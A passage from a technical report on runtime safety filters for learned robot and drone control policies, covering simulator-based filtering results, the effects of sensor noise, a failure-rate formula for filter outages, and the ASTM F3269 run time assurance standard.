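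The filter copies the simulator's current state and tests the policy's proposed half-second of movement in the copy. If the movement breaks a rule, the filter tests 15 other proposals from the same policy and executes the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tests two simple motions that lift the arm.

With an exact simulator, the filter raised the share of safe runs in all eight combinations of policy and task set, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The largest gain came mostly from a coffee-making task that the policy completed in fewer than a tenth of unfiltered runs, so the results on a set of ten longer tasks are more useful. On those tasks, one policy succeeded in 88% of unfiltered runs but was safe in only 70.5%. With the filter, it succeeded in 83% and was safe in 94%. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 62% to 81.5%.

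A real robot has no exact simulator. When Bolla added random errors with a median of 3.18 mm to the object positions, the filter lost 70% of its benefit on one task set and 34% on another. Part of the loss came from errors that made some objects appear to have moved too far already, so the filter could no longer detect new violations. Checking alternatives also took too long, at 5 to 8 seconds on the test computer, while the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

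Learned models could not replace the simulator. They recognised dangerous situations well, but they identified the safer of two proposals in the same situation only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For one policy, however, most of the benefit didn't require choosing between proposals. Checking the policy's proposal and switching to a lifting motion when necessary, as a simplex filter would, came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full filter on the two task sets tested.

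Interventions can also push a policy trained on demonstrations into situations that its demonstrations don't cover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the policy can continue after an intervention.

### The case for removal

The filters in S2C and *FAITH* are fast enough to run on real robots, so computing time is a weak reason to remove them. Replacing *FAITH*'s network with a numerical search made it 18 times slower without making it safer. Computing time is a stronger reason for the twenty-robot teams of Gadipudi and colleagues, where the joint filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step and a robot's policy takes 0.6. The joint filter also needs every robot's state and proposed action, which would still have to be collected with a faster processor.

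*Policy Library CBF* (2026) explains that a filter that has data only on the area its sensors currently cover generally cannot certify safety for all future time without strong assumptions about what lies beyond. The paper's method therefore checks safety over a limited horizon. If nothing in the surroundings moves, a cautious filter can treat everything out of view as a wall. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and sees 2 metres ahead would then have to stay below 2 m/s. If people can walk into view, even that speed may be unsafe.

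Noisy position estimates can make a filter almost useless. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 small drones that had to change speed to stay at least 100 metres apart. The policy was trained with PPO on accurate positions. In the tests, interference could shift each reported position by up to 60 metres in each direction, always in the way that best hid the danger.

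One study compared two uses of the same worst-case estimate of the traffic. An action filter checked the policy's chosen action against the estimate and replaced the action if necessary, which barely improved safety. An observation filter gave the estimate to the policy as input and left the choice of action to the policy. The observation filter reduced near-collisions by 90%.

One reason may be that the action filter looks only one second ahead. A single action changes a drone's speed by about 2.6 m/s, which shifts its position by less than 3 metres in that second, so the filter can do little about a conflict that is already close. The policy, by contrast, had learned to slow down early. The observation filter works only because the policy can avoid other aircraft by itself, so it would probably do little for a policy that had relied on a filter to avoid them.

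### The filter as a backup

The third option is to train a policy that is safe without the filter and keep the filter anyway. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system works this way, because the pilot normally avoids the ground without it.

Let q be the share of runs in which the filter is out of action, f_on the failure rate with the filter and f_off the failure rate without it. The overall failure rate is

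(1 − q) · f_on + q · f_off.

The second term is the risk from filter outages, which depends on how well the policy performs without the filter. The table calculates this risk for four policies from earlier sections, two from the robot teams of Gadipudi and colleagues and two from the CBF-RL navigation test. It assumes the filter is out for one run in 1,000. The last column gives the outage rate that would cause one failure per million runs.

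| Policy | Failure rate without filter | Failures from outages per million runs | Outage rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot team, SAC | 98.3% | 983 | 1 in 983,000 |
| Navigation, filter only | 61.3% | 613 | 1 in 613,000 |
| Navigation, filter and penalty | 7.3% | 73 | 1 in 73,000 |
| Robot team, distilled | about 1% at most | 10 at most | 1 in 10,000 |

With the SAC policy, the filter is a single point of failure because almost every outage causes a collision. An accident with the distilled policy requires both an outage and a mistake by the policy.

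The same formula shows why a fairly safe policy should keep its filter where possible. If the filter is available in all but one run in 1,000, the navigation policy trained with the filter and penalty fails in about 1.0% of runs overall, compared with 7.3% without the filter.

The calculation requires the policy's failure rate in the conditions where outages occur, which may be worse than average. If bright sunlight blinds a camera that both the policy and the filter use, the filter drops out just when the policy is least reliable. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of ordinary unfiltered runs but 20% of unfiltered runs in bright sunlight. If sunlight causes all the outages, an outage rate of one in 1,000 runs leads to a failure in one run in 5,000 instead of one in 100,000. Separate sensors and power supplies reduce this risk. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, also mentions reserved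 memory bandwidth and separate real-time controllers as ways to isolate a safety function from other software. It adds that a filter needs up-to-date state estimates and a fallback for when its own calculation fails.

A policy that doesn't rely on the filter to be safe also helps when the filter is working but imperfect. Suppose the filter misses 1% of unsafe proposals at random. A policy that makes 50 unsafe proposals per run will get at least one past the filter in about 40% of runs. For a policy that makes one unsafe proposal every ten runs, this happens in 0.1% of runs.

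A filter that almost never intervenes can fail unnoticed. If a fault arises once in 10,000 runs and nobody finds it for 100 runs, the filter is broken about 1% of the time. It therefore needs regular tests with deliberately unsafe proposals.

Making the policy independent of the filter may reduce performance only slightly. In the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the correction weight that closed the gap in return between filtered and unfiltered flight lowered the filtered return by only about 1%. The unfiltered drones still broke some constraints, however. The loss in performance could be much larger where the policy lacks information that the filter has.

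### What the aviation standard requires

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of system. The standards organisation ASTM published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) in 2021, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It uses the term "complex function" for the component that the filter keeps within bounds, which may be a learned policy, a commercial product without available source code, or a human pilot.

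ASTM presents run time assurance as an alternative to proving at design time that the complex function is safe. The strict obligations therefore fall on the filter, whose components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, their account of the draft, that this is the level the complex function would have needed. This rule allows for the worst case in the outage formula, where f_off is 1 and every outage causes a failure.

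The standard separates requirements, which use the word "shall", from recommendations, which use "should". The ASTM requirements include the following:

- The designer must measure and address delays, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- The aircraft may use the system only where both a monitor and a recovery function cover the situation.
- The designer must make sure that failures of the filter's own components are detected and handled.

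The designer is not required to show that the complex function would be safe alone, but is advised to design, test and validate it so that it performs as intended, and not to use run time assurance "as a substitute for poor complex function design". Another recommendation is to prevent frequent switching between the complex function and the recovery function. A policy that constantly triggers its filter would conflict with this recommendation.

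A dependent policy could therefore meet the mandatory requirements while going against the recommendations. ASTM also intends the standard to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. A manufacturer could then replace an independent policy with a dependent one that performs equally well with the filter on, and notice the difference only when the filter fails. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one incentive to do more than the minimum, citing earlier work suggesting that a designer could receive partial credit toward certification for assurance work already done on the complex function.
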